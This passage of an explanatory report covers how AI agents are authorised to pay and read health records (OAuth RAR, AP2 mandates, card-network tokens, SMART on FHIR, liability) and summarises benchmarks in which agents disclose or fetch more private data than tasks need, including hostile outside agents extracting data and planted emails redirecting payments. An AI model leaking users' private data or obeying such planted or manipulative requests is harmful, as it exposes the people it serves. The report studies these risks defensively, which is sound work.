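A token can identify both Maria and her assistant and still permit far more than she intended. Suppose she grants the agent a scope called "make payments" so that it can pay the clinic's 50-euro deposit. Her payment provider would then also let the agent pay 5,000 euros to a stranger. A scope called "read records" is also too broad, since it covers her psychiatric notes as well as her ECG. Limiting the token to ten minutes helps little, because an agent can make the wrong payment in a second.

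A scope is a name that a service chooses in advance, so a bank could define one for payments under 100 euros, but not one for every combination of payee, amount and date. NIST notes that concern about coarse, fixed scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that can describe a single transaction.

### Describing one payment

The IETF published RAR in May 2023 as RFC 9396. The application sends the authorisation server a structured description of what it wants to do. For Maria's deposit, the description might look like this:

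| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Start a payment |
| Payee | The cardiology clinic, with its account number |
| Amount | 50.00 euros |
| Reference | The booking number |
| Valid until | 18:00 today |

The payment provider shows Maria these details and, if she approves, issues a token tied to them. When the agent asks for the payment, the provider compares the request with what she approved. It refuses a request that is for 51 euros, names a different account or arrives at 18:05. It also has to record that the agent has used the permission, or the agent could pay the deposit twice.

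RAR standardises how an application sends the description but leaves most of the fields to each service. Two banks may use different formats for the same payment, so an agent's developer has to support both. The description also comes from the agent's side, so if a planted email has replaced the clinic's account number, the request will contain the false number. The provider will enforce the request as written once Maria has approved it.

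### What everyone signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

With RAR, the payment provider knows what Maria approved, but the clinic has no proof of it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives each party signed evidence. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version used separate signed records, called mandates, for the customer's intent, the final basket and the payment.

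The current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, has only two kinds. A checkout mandate tells the seller what the customer agreed to buy, and a payment mandate tells the payment companies what they may charge. If Maria is present to approve the deposit, the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent arranges the appointment. The clinic signs a checkout, a statement of what it is selling and at what price.
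2. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the clinic's checkout, which ties them to this one purchase. The payment mandate also names the payee, the amount and the card.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in Maria's wallet app, shows her the contents. She approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. This may be her bank or a wallet company. It checks the signature and the details, and returns a token for this payment.
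5. The agent gives the clinic the token and the checkout mandate. The clinic checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed.
6. The clinic's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout and takes the money.
7. The clinic and the processor issue signed receipts, which refer to the mandates by their hashes.

The bank that issued Maria's card may also see the payment mandate through the card network. The bank learns the payee and the amount, but the hash doesn't directly reveal what she bought. It could try to guess by hashing likely checkouts and looking for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring the clinic to use a signature method that involves a random number, so identical purchases produce different hashes.

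All these checks must run in ordinary code, which persuasive text can't influence, even if a seller or bank uses a language model to communicate. The trusted surface must not use a language model at all.

However, the signature may not be Maria's own. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one model in which the user has her own key and another in which the agent's company signs for her. In the second model, the bank must rely on the company's statement that Maria approved. An intruder who gains control of the company's signing system can produce valid mandates for all its customers.

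### Payments while the user is away

Maria may want the agent to take the first appointment that becomes free, even if that happens at three in the morning. AP2 handles this with open mandates, which state limits instead of a finished purchase. She could allow one payment of up to 50 euros, to this clinic only, before Friday. She could also limit what the agent buys, which card it uses, how often it pays and how much it spends in total.

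The trusted surface signs the open mandates, which include the agent's public key. When the agent finds an appointment, it signs the final mandates with its private key and presents both sets. The bank and the clinic check that the purchase falls within the limits. A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

A seller that can't tell whether an offer meets the customer's conditions can refuse and ask her to approve the purchase herself. This matters because AP2's limits work best on facts a program can compare, such as a product number or a price, and no program can check that a blood-pressure monitor is "good value".

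AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the last one, so that it doesn't use one approval for several purchases. But this relies on the agent, which is the party most likely to malfunction. A careful bank would also track how each mandate is used, as it must already do for mandates with a total budget.

AP2 is better at detecting changes made after Maria approves a checkout than deception before she approves it. If a fake clinic signs its own checkout and she approves it, every check succeeds. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that payment executives have already seen agents buy from fake online shops that never deliver. AP2 also doesn't specify how one agent could pass a mandate to another, so it doesn't solve the problem of long delegation chains.

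### Visa, Mastercard and the standards groups

Visa and Mastercard both replace the customer's card number with a token made for agents. According to Mint, these tokens are sent with information about what the customer wants, the most she will spend and whether the agent is trusted.

Visa's and Mastercard's products overlap so much that it is hard to call either design safer. Under Visa's rules, companies that offer agent payments must register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Mastercard's Agent Pay checks that the buyer has authorised the agent and tells both the merchant and the bank that an agent is paying. A separate Mastercard product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

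In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a FIDO payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop both contributions. A second group works on how users delegate actions to agents without exposing their credentials. The FIDO Alliance says its chairs come from CVS Health, a pharmacy and health-insurance company, and from Google and OpenAI, which develop agents.

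EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, is working on lasting permissions. A signature can prove that Maria set a monthly budget of 200 euros, but not how much of it her agent has already spent at other shops. EMVCo's draft framework proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where the companies involved could register and look up the current state of her permission. This would help them enforce a budget across shops, but whoever runs the layer would also learn a good deal about what people intend to buy.

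| Organisation | What it offers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Tokens for agents, and rules for the companies that run them | In November 2026 it extended its testing programme to merchants and their payment companies, with more than 140 participants |
| Mastercard | Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | In use at Shopify's Shop Pay, though Mastercard calls overall volumes not yet significant |
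| American Express | Intent Intelligence, a record of the customer's approved instructions | Published in October 2026, with no live integrations at that point |
| FIDO Alliance | Common standards based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent | In development since April 2026 |
| EMVCo | Shared records of lasting permissions | Draft, open for comments until 30 September 2026 |

Visa describes its programme as a test of whether merchants and payment companies can recognise, authenticate and process agents' payments, so routine use is still some way off. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Otherwise, Maria's agent might be able to pay one clinic but not another.

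A simpler method already limits a payment to one purchase. The payments company Stripe can give an agent a one-time virtual card for exactly the purchase amount, then charge the customer's real card. The method works with cards from banks, including JPMorgan Chase, that haven't adopted the new tokens. But merchants complain of higher fees, because card networks class the virtual card as a commercial one, and some say it complicates returns. Mastercard doesn't support the method and wants full tokenisation, which would also give it a larger role.

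### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

A signed mandate can show what Maria approved, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who loses the money. In the United States, that depends on how the agent paid.

Mondaq explains that the law presumes a transfer from a bank account was authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. A credit card payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If she wins, the merchant usually bears the loss.

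*The Next Wave Arrives*, a study by the non-profit FinRegLab (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), also finds that the usual protections generally exclude payments made by someone the customer authorised. The customer has to absorb the initial loss and seek compensation from that person. Mint reports that some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is like lending it to a relative or friend.

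| What happens | Who probably bears the loss in the United States |
|---|---|
| The agent transfers too much from Maria's bank account | Maria, unless she can recover it from the agent's company |
| The agent buys the wrong item with her credit card | Maria, or the merchant if she successfully disputes the purchase |
| A thief uses her card details without any authority from her | Usually the merchant, for an online purchase |
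| A planted email tricks her agent into paying a criminal | Unclear, because the agent had authority but a criminal directed it |

Maria's claim against the agent's company may be hard to prove. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any reasonable instruction includes a connection she can catch. A court would have to examine what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A mandate would help show what she said and provide a record, but it can't show a condition that nobody thought to include.

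American Express has promised to go further than the law by protecting eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if they used a registered agent that sent the company their authenticated instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and that claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best". The company has not yet published the full terms. The promise would help Maria if she asked for a particular monitor under 80 dollars and got a different one, but perhaps not if she just asked for a nice one.

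*American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that the company would treat payments by a compromised agent as fraud instead of error. The company also says merchants won't have to refund purchases that went wrong because of the agent's mistake. That addresses a problem Quick and colleagues identify: merchants usually bear the losses from disputed online card payments, so they have a financial reason to block agents. Some people in the industry want to relieve merchants of this liability and have agent companies warn customers that they are giving up some of their rights. This would make merchants more willing to accept agents, but it would move the loss to customers, who are least able to inspect the agents.

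UK authentication rules require a payment company to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that a customer might authenticate once, when setting up the agent, or put a merchant on a list of trusted payees. Whether either approach satisfies the rules depends on how the system obtains the customer's consent. The article finds no specific guidance on who is liable for an agent's payment.

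A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) reports that a government consultation, which closed on 6 October, asked how authentication, consent and liability rules should change for agents. For now, the Financial Conduct Authority leaves much of the decision to firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator asks them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all.

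### Limiting access to a health record

A program can compare a payment's amount and payee exactly, but permission to read a medical record is harder to make precise. The main technical standard for this permission is SMART on FHIR. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) divides a record into typed pieces, such as observations, diagnoses, prescriptions and documents. SMART uses OAuth to control which pieces an application can access.

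A SMART scope specifies whose records the application may use, which type of record, and what it may do with them. In the current notation, "r" means read and "s" means search.

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Reading and searching one patient's measurements and test results |
| The same, restricted to the category "laboratory" | Reading and searching that patient's laboratory results only |
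| patient/*.rs | Reading and searching every type of record about that patient |
| user/Observation.rs | Reading and searching the measurements of every patient whose records the logged-in person may see |

When Maria logs in at the record service, she may be able to choose between her own record and her son's. The service returns the chosen patient's number with the access token. If the token has a "patient" scope, the service must refuse requests for anyone else's data. A "user" scope is much riskier for a doctor's assistant, because the doctor may have access to thousands of patients' records.

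These scopes can't easily isolate one ECG. Depending on the hospital, the tracing may be stored as an observation, a diagnostic report or a scanned document, so an agent without that information may request all three types. Documents can also contain unrelated information. The cardiology letter attached to the ECG might mention Maria's depression, and restricting access by record type won't remove that sentence. RAR has a field for identifying a particular item, which could hold the ECG's number, but the record service would have to support it.

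Today's consumer health agents have little reason to request access to only one record. ChatGPT's health feature and Amazon's Health AI both answer questions from a person's medical history, and they would be nearly useless for that if they could read only one file. Maria's errand, by contrast, needs only narrow access. A developer who wants one assistant to do both could keep the two permissions separate, so that the assistant can't read her full history while booking an appointment.

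### Proving that the patient is Maria

SMART relies on the record service to identify the person logging in. A hospital that checked Maria's identity card before giving her an account has already established who she is. When she logs in, her password or passkey shows that the same person has returned.

Before an app can fetch Maria's records from hospitals where she has no account, somebody must verify her identity. The rules of TEFCA, the US national framework for exchanging health records, require a level of checking called IAL2 for patients' own requests. The US guidelines on digital identity describe this level. In a typical online check, Maria photographs her passport or driving licence. The checking company tests whether the document is genuine and whether its details match other sources, then compares her face with the photo on the document.

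The hospital still has to find the right file, usually by matching the name, date of birth, address and similar details, and two patients can share some of these. Identity proofing makes it harder for a stranger to pose as Maria, but the hospital can still confuse her with another patient of the same name.

### Epic's suit against Health Gorilla

US hospitals exchange patients' records through national networks when a doctor says they are for treatment, often without asking the patient each time. A false claim about the purpose can therefore give someone access to a record even if everyone has identified themselves correctly.

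Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, and several healthcare organisations sued Health Gorilla and other companies in a federal court in California in January 2026. Health Gorilla connects healthcare companies to the exchange networks. The plaintiffs allege that some of Health Gorilla's clients obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by claiming to treat those patients, when they wanted to profit from the data, for example by supplying it to lawyers looking for clients. Health Gorilla denies the allegations.

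The dispute concerns a weakness that AI agents would inherit, although it isn't about agents. A program can check the signature on a request that gives "treatment" as its purpose, but not whether the doctor has a patient to treat. Hospitals can't telephone every patient first, because a doctor in an emergency needs the record at once. For a planned visit like Maria's, the network could ask for evidence such as a booking or her approval. This would take little time and make it harder to collect records in bulk.

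### What human approval catches

All of these methods eventually require a person's approval, which works best when that person can recognise the mistake. Maria would probably notice a deposit of 500 euros, a request for her psychiatric notes or a payment to a shop she has never heard of, but she is much less likely to notice a wrong digit in an account number. If a criminal's clinic has a believable name, she may see no reason on the screen to refuse.

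Frequent requests make approval less useful. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep their agent working. It compares this to an attack in which thieves who have a victim's password keep sending login requests to her phone until she approves one. An agent that asks too often can produce the same result without an attacker.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, people who approve everything without reading are right 99.9% of the time, so their daily experience gives them no reason to read more carefully. Quick and colleagues find a similar pattern in financial apps, where a stream of privacy notices and consent requests leads many people to accept the default. They also cite research suggesting that people tend to overestimate how much control they keep.

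Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. To measure fatigue, a researcher would have to insert some harmful requests and count how many people approve them, preferably after weeks of ordinary use. Programmers may also respond to permission requests differently from patients.

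NIST describes another risk in the requests. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which asks the user for more information during a task. It can help an agent do what Maria wants, but someone could also use it to ask for her password. MCP's guidance warns developers not to request sensitive information this way. If an agent asks Maria many harmless questions, she may become more willing to answer a dangerous one.

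### Approving a plan in advance

NIST says AI companies are working on approved "flight plans", which let the user agree to a set of actions at the start. Maria's might read as follows:

1. Find the cardiologist's referral letter in my mailbox.
2. Find my free times in the next two weeks.
3. Book an appointment at the clinic I have selected.
4. Send that clinic my ECG of 3 March.
5. Pay it a deposit of no more than 50 euros.

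She reads one page instead of answering a dozen questions. The agent asks again only if it needs to do something outside the plan, for instance because the clinic wants 80 euros. A new request then means that something unusual has happened, so she has more reason to read it.

The plan protects her only if ordinary program code enforces it, since planted text could lead a language model to treat sending the whole record as part of step 4. AP2's open mandates enforce the plan for the payment, and CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, applies the same idea to the other steps.

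Approving a vague plan can be worse than answering frequent questions. A plan like "Contact the clinic and send whatever it needs" would let a dishonest clinic request anything. But Maria can't name the clinic in advance, because she will only learn which one it is from the letter. The agent could pause after step 1, ask her to confirm the clinic, and use only that clinic's address for the remaining steps.

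Mondaq recommends separate approval for unusual merchants or amounts and for new payment methods. This seems a sensible addition, as long as the developer keeps such cases rare. Mondaq also notes that asking users to review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to ask too little, although a cautious legal department has a reason to ask too much.

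### Does the user see what she signs?

Approval means little if the screen shows "50 euros to the clinic" but the signed data specifies something else. A language model could cause such a mismatch by summarising a request incorrectly or by following planted instructions. AP2 reduces this risk by having the trusted surface display the mandate's contents and then sign them. The agent can suggest the contents but can't write a more reassuring version for the screen.

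Two gaps remain. First, the same company may supply both the agent and the trusted surface, so a fault or intruder at that company could affect both what Maria sees and what she signs. A separate app from her bank would give stronger protection but add a step. Second, the data may be accurate but hard to understand. The clinic's payment might go to a holding company whose name she doesn't recognise, and if legitimate payments often show unfamiliar names, she will learn to ignore them.

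A mandate for 50 euros names the payee, but the ordinary SMART grant Maria approves at the record service doesn't name the clinic that will receive her ECG. The service's consent screen can show that the assistant is asking to read her observations. The clinic's name may appear on a screen in the assistant, but the record service can't check it there.

The record service could close this gap by sending the file itself. It would show Maria the date of the ECG and the clinic's verified name on one screen. If she approved, it would send that file to that clinic. Her agent could arrange the transfer without holding the ECG, much as it can arrange a payment without seeing her card number. Both the record service and the clinic would have to support this, and the service would need a reliable way to look up the clinic's address.

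## How often agents disclose more than a task needs

When Maria approves sharing one ECG with one clinic, her approval doesn't cover everything else her agent might tell the clinic. The clinic's booking agent may ask whether she takes any medication or why Tuesday doesn't suit her, and her agent can find both answers in her mailbox and calendar. If it replies that she takes an antidepressant and has a job interview on Tuesday, it has told the clinic more than the booking requires, although nobody faked an identity, stole a token or planted an instruction.

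In *Agents of Chaos*, agents gave mail to people who had no right to any of it. But the clinic has a right to some of Maria's data, so her agent has to decide how much to send.

### Contextual integrity

A list of secret facts can't settle that question, because the clinic should receive the ECG and most other companies shouldn't. Researchers usually turn to contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004 and that *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls the standard framework. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information under the norms of a particular setting. Five features describe a flow:

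| Feature | ECG to the clinic | ECG to a travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria's agent | Maria's agent |
| Recipient | The cardiology clinic | The travel agent |
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Heart tracing | Heart tracing |
| Condition of transfer | For treatment, under medical confidentiality | For a holiday booking, with no medical confidentiality |

The two transfers differ only in the recipient and the condition, but that is enough to make the second inappropriate. If Maria needs help at the airport, the travel agent has to know that she can't walk far but doesn't need her ECG. If the clinic later sold the ECG to an advertiser, that would also break the norm, because Maria sent it for treatment.

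Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the theory helps judge whether an agent should share something it is technically permitted to share. Maria's access token can't be used to judge this, because it only determines what the agent can fetch.

Early tests asked language models about privacy directly. In one, ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). But *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's stated judgement about privacy may not predict what it does during a task. Newer tests therefore record what agents send while carrying out whole tasks.

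### Outside agents that ask for too much

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) had assistants talk to outside agents that sold travel, property or insurance. Its 12 fictional users had emails, calendars, bank transactions and medical histories. Each assistant had an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday, and the outside agent could offer 158 to 184 options.

In each of 611 privacy tests, the hostile outside agent tried to obtain one particular item and gave a plausible reason for wanting it. It could only talk, so its requests resembled those an over-curious but genuine company might make.

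The researchers counted leaks as follows:

1. Before the test, they marked the exact passages in the user's files that contained the private item. Where the task needed the fact in a general form, they also wrote an acceptable version. For parents who visit every month from a named city, it was that the user needs room for guests.
2. The assistant and the outside agent talked over several turns, while another language model played the part of the user's files and tools.
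3. GPT-5 read the assistant's messages to the outside agent and checked whether the marked details appeared in them.
4. GPT-5 also checked how much of the plan the assistant had completed, and matched its choices to ratings, prepared beforehand, of how well each option suited the user.

The table shows the share of attempts that obtained the private item. A dash marks models with travel results only.

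| Model | Leaks, all three areas | Leaks, travel | Travel plan completed | Suitability of travel choices (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 8.1 |
| Grok 3 | – | 68.0% | 99.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 67.2% | 90.5% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 55.8% | 95.2% | 8.1 |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 53.4% | 75.5% | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 32.5% | 65.3% | 7.9 |
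| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 27.6% | 83.1% | 7.2 |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that models which personalise plans better also leak more. The travel results broadly support this, since the models that completed more of the plan generally leaked more (a rank correlation of 0.82 across seven models). An assistant that gives up early probably has fewer chances to reveal anything. But a good plan doesn't seem to require this much disclosure. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more of the plan than o3-mini and leaked about half as often, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose options as suitable as GPT-5's while leaking much less.

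For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper also shows how leaks varied with the relation between the data and the task:

| Private data | Insurance | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for the task, but only in general form | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Related to the task, but unnecessary | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| Unrelated to the task | 57.7% | 71.7% |

The assistant disclosed data more often when it was more closely related to the task. The groups are small, and the figure for unrelated data in insurance has a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. The highest rates also reflect a strict standard, because an assistant failed if it gave exact details when a general answer would have been enough. In one conversation, the outside agent asked about sports equipment for a supposed safety assessment. The assistant listed two purchases with their dates, prices, shop and town, when it could have said only that the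 user owned climbing and diving gear.

In seven conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the outside agent usually made its excessive request in the second or third turn, after giving useful recommendations. The assistants didn't ask for evidence that the supposed requirement existed. Maria's agent could make the same mistake if a clinic called a full list of her prescriptions "standard procedure" for a first visit.

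The outside agents also made 253 attempts to get assistants to act against the user's wishes, for example by cancelling an insurance policy. These succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 10.7% of cases, compared with 72.9% for the privacy attempts.

### Leaks between cooperating agents

Maria sees her agent's final confirmation, but not what it wrote to the booking company's sub-agent. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested whether such messages contain more private information than the final answer. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 pieces of private information, and the agents needed three of them.

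Five models attempted each task once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. The researchers obtained 4,979 usable records and checked each for private data that the task didn't require.

| Where the data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
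| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced unneeded data in the final answer but exposed data in more runs overall. In 41.7% of all runs, the messages or memory contained unneeded data but the final answer did not. A check of the final answer would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper's abstract understates the problem by presenting 41.7% as the share of violations missed, when it is a share of all runs, including those without leaks. A filter on the final answer would miss the same leaks because it doesn't inspect the messages between agents.

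Healthcare had the widest gap, with 62.4% of runs giving a clean final answer but leaking data internally. Leak rates also varied widely between models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, messages between the agents leaked data in 28.1% of runs and the final answer did in 3.3%. The rates for GPT-4o were 76.8% and 17.2%.

Half of the tasks involved no attacker, but messages between agents leaked data about as often in runs without an attack (69.3%) as in those with the strongest attacks (66.3%). El Yagoubi and colleagues found lower rates, 28% to 35%, in a smaller test of four agent frameworks. They attribute the difference to the absence of attackers in that test, but their main results contradict this explanation.

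Whether such a message harms anyone depends on who runs the second agent. If both agents belong to one company, the data may never reach an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues still count the message because they apply data minimisation inside organisations too, and because a thief or an infrastructure provider might read stored messages. Maria's case is clearer because her assistant would be giving her diagnosis to a separate booking company that needs only her preferred times.

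### Data sent to the wrong tool

Hu and colleagues tested nine models without an attacker. They gave the models 2,150 tasks that each required several tools, and recorded what every tool received. They had decided beforehand which private facts each tool needed. A clinic's payment tool, for instance, may receive the patient's type of insurance but not her symptoms.

Their basic measure is a fraction:

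over-disclosure rate = forbidden facts that the tools received ÷ forbidden facts that they could have received

Suppose Maria's errand involves seven private facts and the payment tool needs two of them. The other five are forbidden at that step. If her agent mentions her suspected diagnosis in the payment note, it has disclosed one of the five forbidden facts, so the rate for that step is 20%.

Hu and colleagues wrote 1,150 of the tasks and adapted the rest from existing tests of tool use. The table gives results for five of the nine models. The last column combines the outcome, the steps completed and whether the tools received the facts they needed.

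| Model | Over-disclosure, new tasks | Over-disclosure, adapted tasks | Task success, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.5% | 15.2% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.4% | 10.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.5% | 10.9% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 27.3% | 13.2% | 97.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 28.6% | 18.8% | 92.3% |

Each new task has about 30 forbidden combinations on average, so a rate of 18% can mean several unnecessary disclosures per task. Unlike in ConVerse, success and disclosure don't rise together here. GPT-5.5 completed nearly as much as Qwen3.6-plus with a third less over-disclosure.

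Most of the over-disclosure was in text that one team writes for another. The over-disclosure rate was 51% for support tickets and 35% for handoff messages. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact. In one clinic task, GPT-5.5 used the patient's details correctly at registration, then copied her name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and the last digits of her card into an administrative summary and a note to another team. The recipients needed only the case status and the next step.

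Removing the "diagnosis" box from a form therefore doesn't solve the problem if the form still has a box for notes. Hu and colleagues think the models treat all the information they encounter during a task as available for every later step.

### Data fetched without need

An agent can also collect too much before it sends anything. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,182 tasks and ten models, again without an attacker. Every task had at least one way to fetch only the necessary data. In one hospital task, for example, the agent needed two blood values. The same tool could return just those values or the patient's full record, including her national identity number and home address.

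The researchers defined the minimum data each task needed beforehand. They counted a violation when a tool returned a listed item outside that minimum, even if the agent never mentioned it. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Fetched unneeded data | The same, completed tasks only | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 48.7% | 80.0% |
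| GPT-4.1 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 22.5% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 54.5% |

Models that completed more tasks generally fetched more unneeded data, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and fetched unneeded data less than half as often.

Much of the extra data was not disclosed during the task. The paper's published outcomes add up to Claude Sonnet 4 revealing a protected fact in its ordinary answer in about 23% of tasks, and GPT-5.1 in about 6%. The researchers then switched off the tools and asked each agent a pointed follow-up question. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed a protected fact in 57.5% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 25.4%. Some of these answers came from agents that had not fetched any listed item, so the follow-up doesn't measure only the effect of fetching too much. Still, a later question or planted instruction could lead a model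 to reveal anything in its input.

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be careful, and naming the protected categories of data, only reduced its rate of unnecessary fetching from 48.2% to 36.5%.

### What each test counts as a leak

| Test | Attacker | What counts as a leak | How the researchers score usefulness | Who or what detects leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVerse | In every conversation | The assistant tells an outside agent a marked private detail | Completed parts of the plan and suitability of the choices | GPT-5 |
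| AgentLeak | In half of the tasks | Unneeded data appears in the answer, a message between agents or memory | Whether the agents achieve the goal | Planted markers, pattern matching and a small language model |
| ToolPrivacyBench | None | A tool receives a fact that it doesn't need | Outcome, completed steps and delivery of needed facts | Matching against listed facts and known variants |
| PrivacyPeek | None | A tool returns data outside the task's minimum | Whether the agent completes the task | Text matching, with GPT-4o for what the agent reveals |

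Because of these differences, GPT-5's 85% in ConVerse can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-5.5's 18% in ToolPrivacyBench. The ConVerse figure is the share of deliberate attempts that succeeded, while the ToolPrivacyBench figure is the share of forbidden combinations in which the agent made a mistake. If Hu and colleagues had instead counted every task with at least one mistake, their percentages would be much higher.

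Some tests don't consider who receives the data. AgentDAM, a test of agents that browse the web, supplies sensitive data with the task and counts any use of it as a leak, according to *PrivacyFlow*. This method is easy to score, but it can't distinguish sharing data with a clinic from sharing the same data with a travel agent.

Usefulness matters because an agent that refuses every request leaks nothing. Zhang and colleagues also calculate their rate using only completed tasks. Hu and colleagues multiply the three parts of their success score and take the cube root, so an agent can't make up for a skipped step with a good final message.

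### Invented users and model judges

These figures don't show how often a real assistant will disclose too much. Hu and colleagues state that their benchmark is a controlled audit and doesn't measure the rate of incidents in real use. Many of their tasks, and those in PrivacyPeek, also concern an organisation's staff handling other people's records. ConVerse is closer to Maria's situation, but it assumes that every company she deals with is trying to extract something.

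Invented mailboxes also contain an unusual amount of private information. One ConVerse email about buying a house mentions the couple's salaries and savings, a fertility appointment and a father's promotion. A real mailbox has fewer private details per message but many more messages, so the true rate of over-disclosure could be lower or higher. The ConVerse assistants also worked without supervision. A product that showed Maria each message before sending it would let her remove the mention of the antidepressant.

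Another problem is that ConVerse tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to write its users, offers and attacks, and GPT-5, which was also the judge. The marked passages limit the judge's discretion, but Gomaa and colleagues report no comparison of its leak verdicts with human ones. El Yagoubi and colleagues had an expert review 100 detected leaks, and the expert confirmed 94. That review couldn't reveal missed leaks, but in a separate check their language-model judge missed 7.4% of leaks.

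Even a perfect judge would depend on someone's decision about what each recipient needs. Two reviewers independently labelled a sample of ToolPrivacyBench and disagreed on about 7% of the combinations. Acceptable disclosure can also differ between users in the same context, according to *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Maria might happily mention her job interview if it got her an earlier appointment, while another patient would object.

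Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable than the absolute rates, because every model faced the same invented users and the same judge. Agreement between studies also gives the overall finding some support. Four teams using different methods found over-disclosure in every model they tested, and three of them found it without any attacker.

### Whether newer models do better

PrivacyPeek offers the most direct comparison between successive model versions. GPT-5.1 showed a real improvement over GPT-4.1 on this test, fetching unneeded data in 20.6% of tasks, down from 27.8%, while completing slightly more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 3.7 percentage points below Claude Sonnet 4's, but the newer model completed fewer tasks, and the difference in rates is small enough to be due to chance.

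AgentLeak and PrivacyPeek measure different behaviour in different sets of models, so comparing their results doesn't show whether a newer version of a model is worse than an older one. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least of the five models in AgentLeak, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, fetched the most unneeded data of the ten in PrivacyPeek.

The newest models in the four tests are from the first half of 2026. Among them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 over-disclosed less than most competitors, but neither came close to avoiding it entirely. Researchers have continued to build tests based on contextual integrity, including *AgentCIScope*, which appeared in October 2026.

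Recent models have become much better at resisting planted instructions, but that progress may not stop them from disclosing more than a task needs. Training against injection teaches a model to ignore instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. A clinic that asks Maria's agent an unnecessary question is still entitled to talk to the agent, so the agent has to recognise that the clinic doesn't need the answer.

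## Ways to give agents and recipients less data

Maria's agent can't tell the clinic that she takes an antidepressant if it has never read that she does. Developers can reduce over-disclosure without improving the model's judgement by limiting what the agent fetches, passes to its model, sends and keeps. In Europe, companies often have a legal duty to do so.

### What the law requires, and of whom

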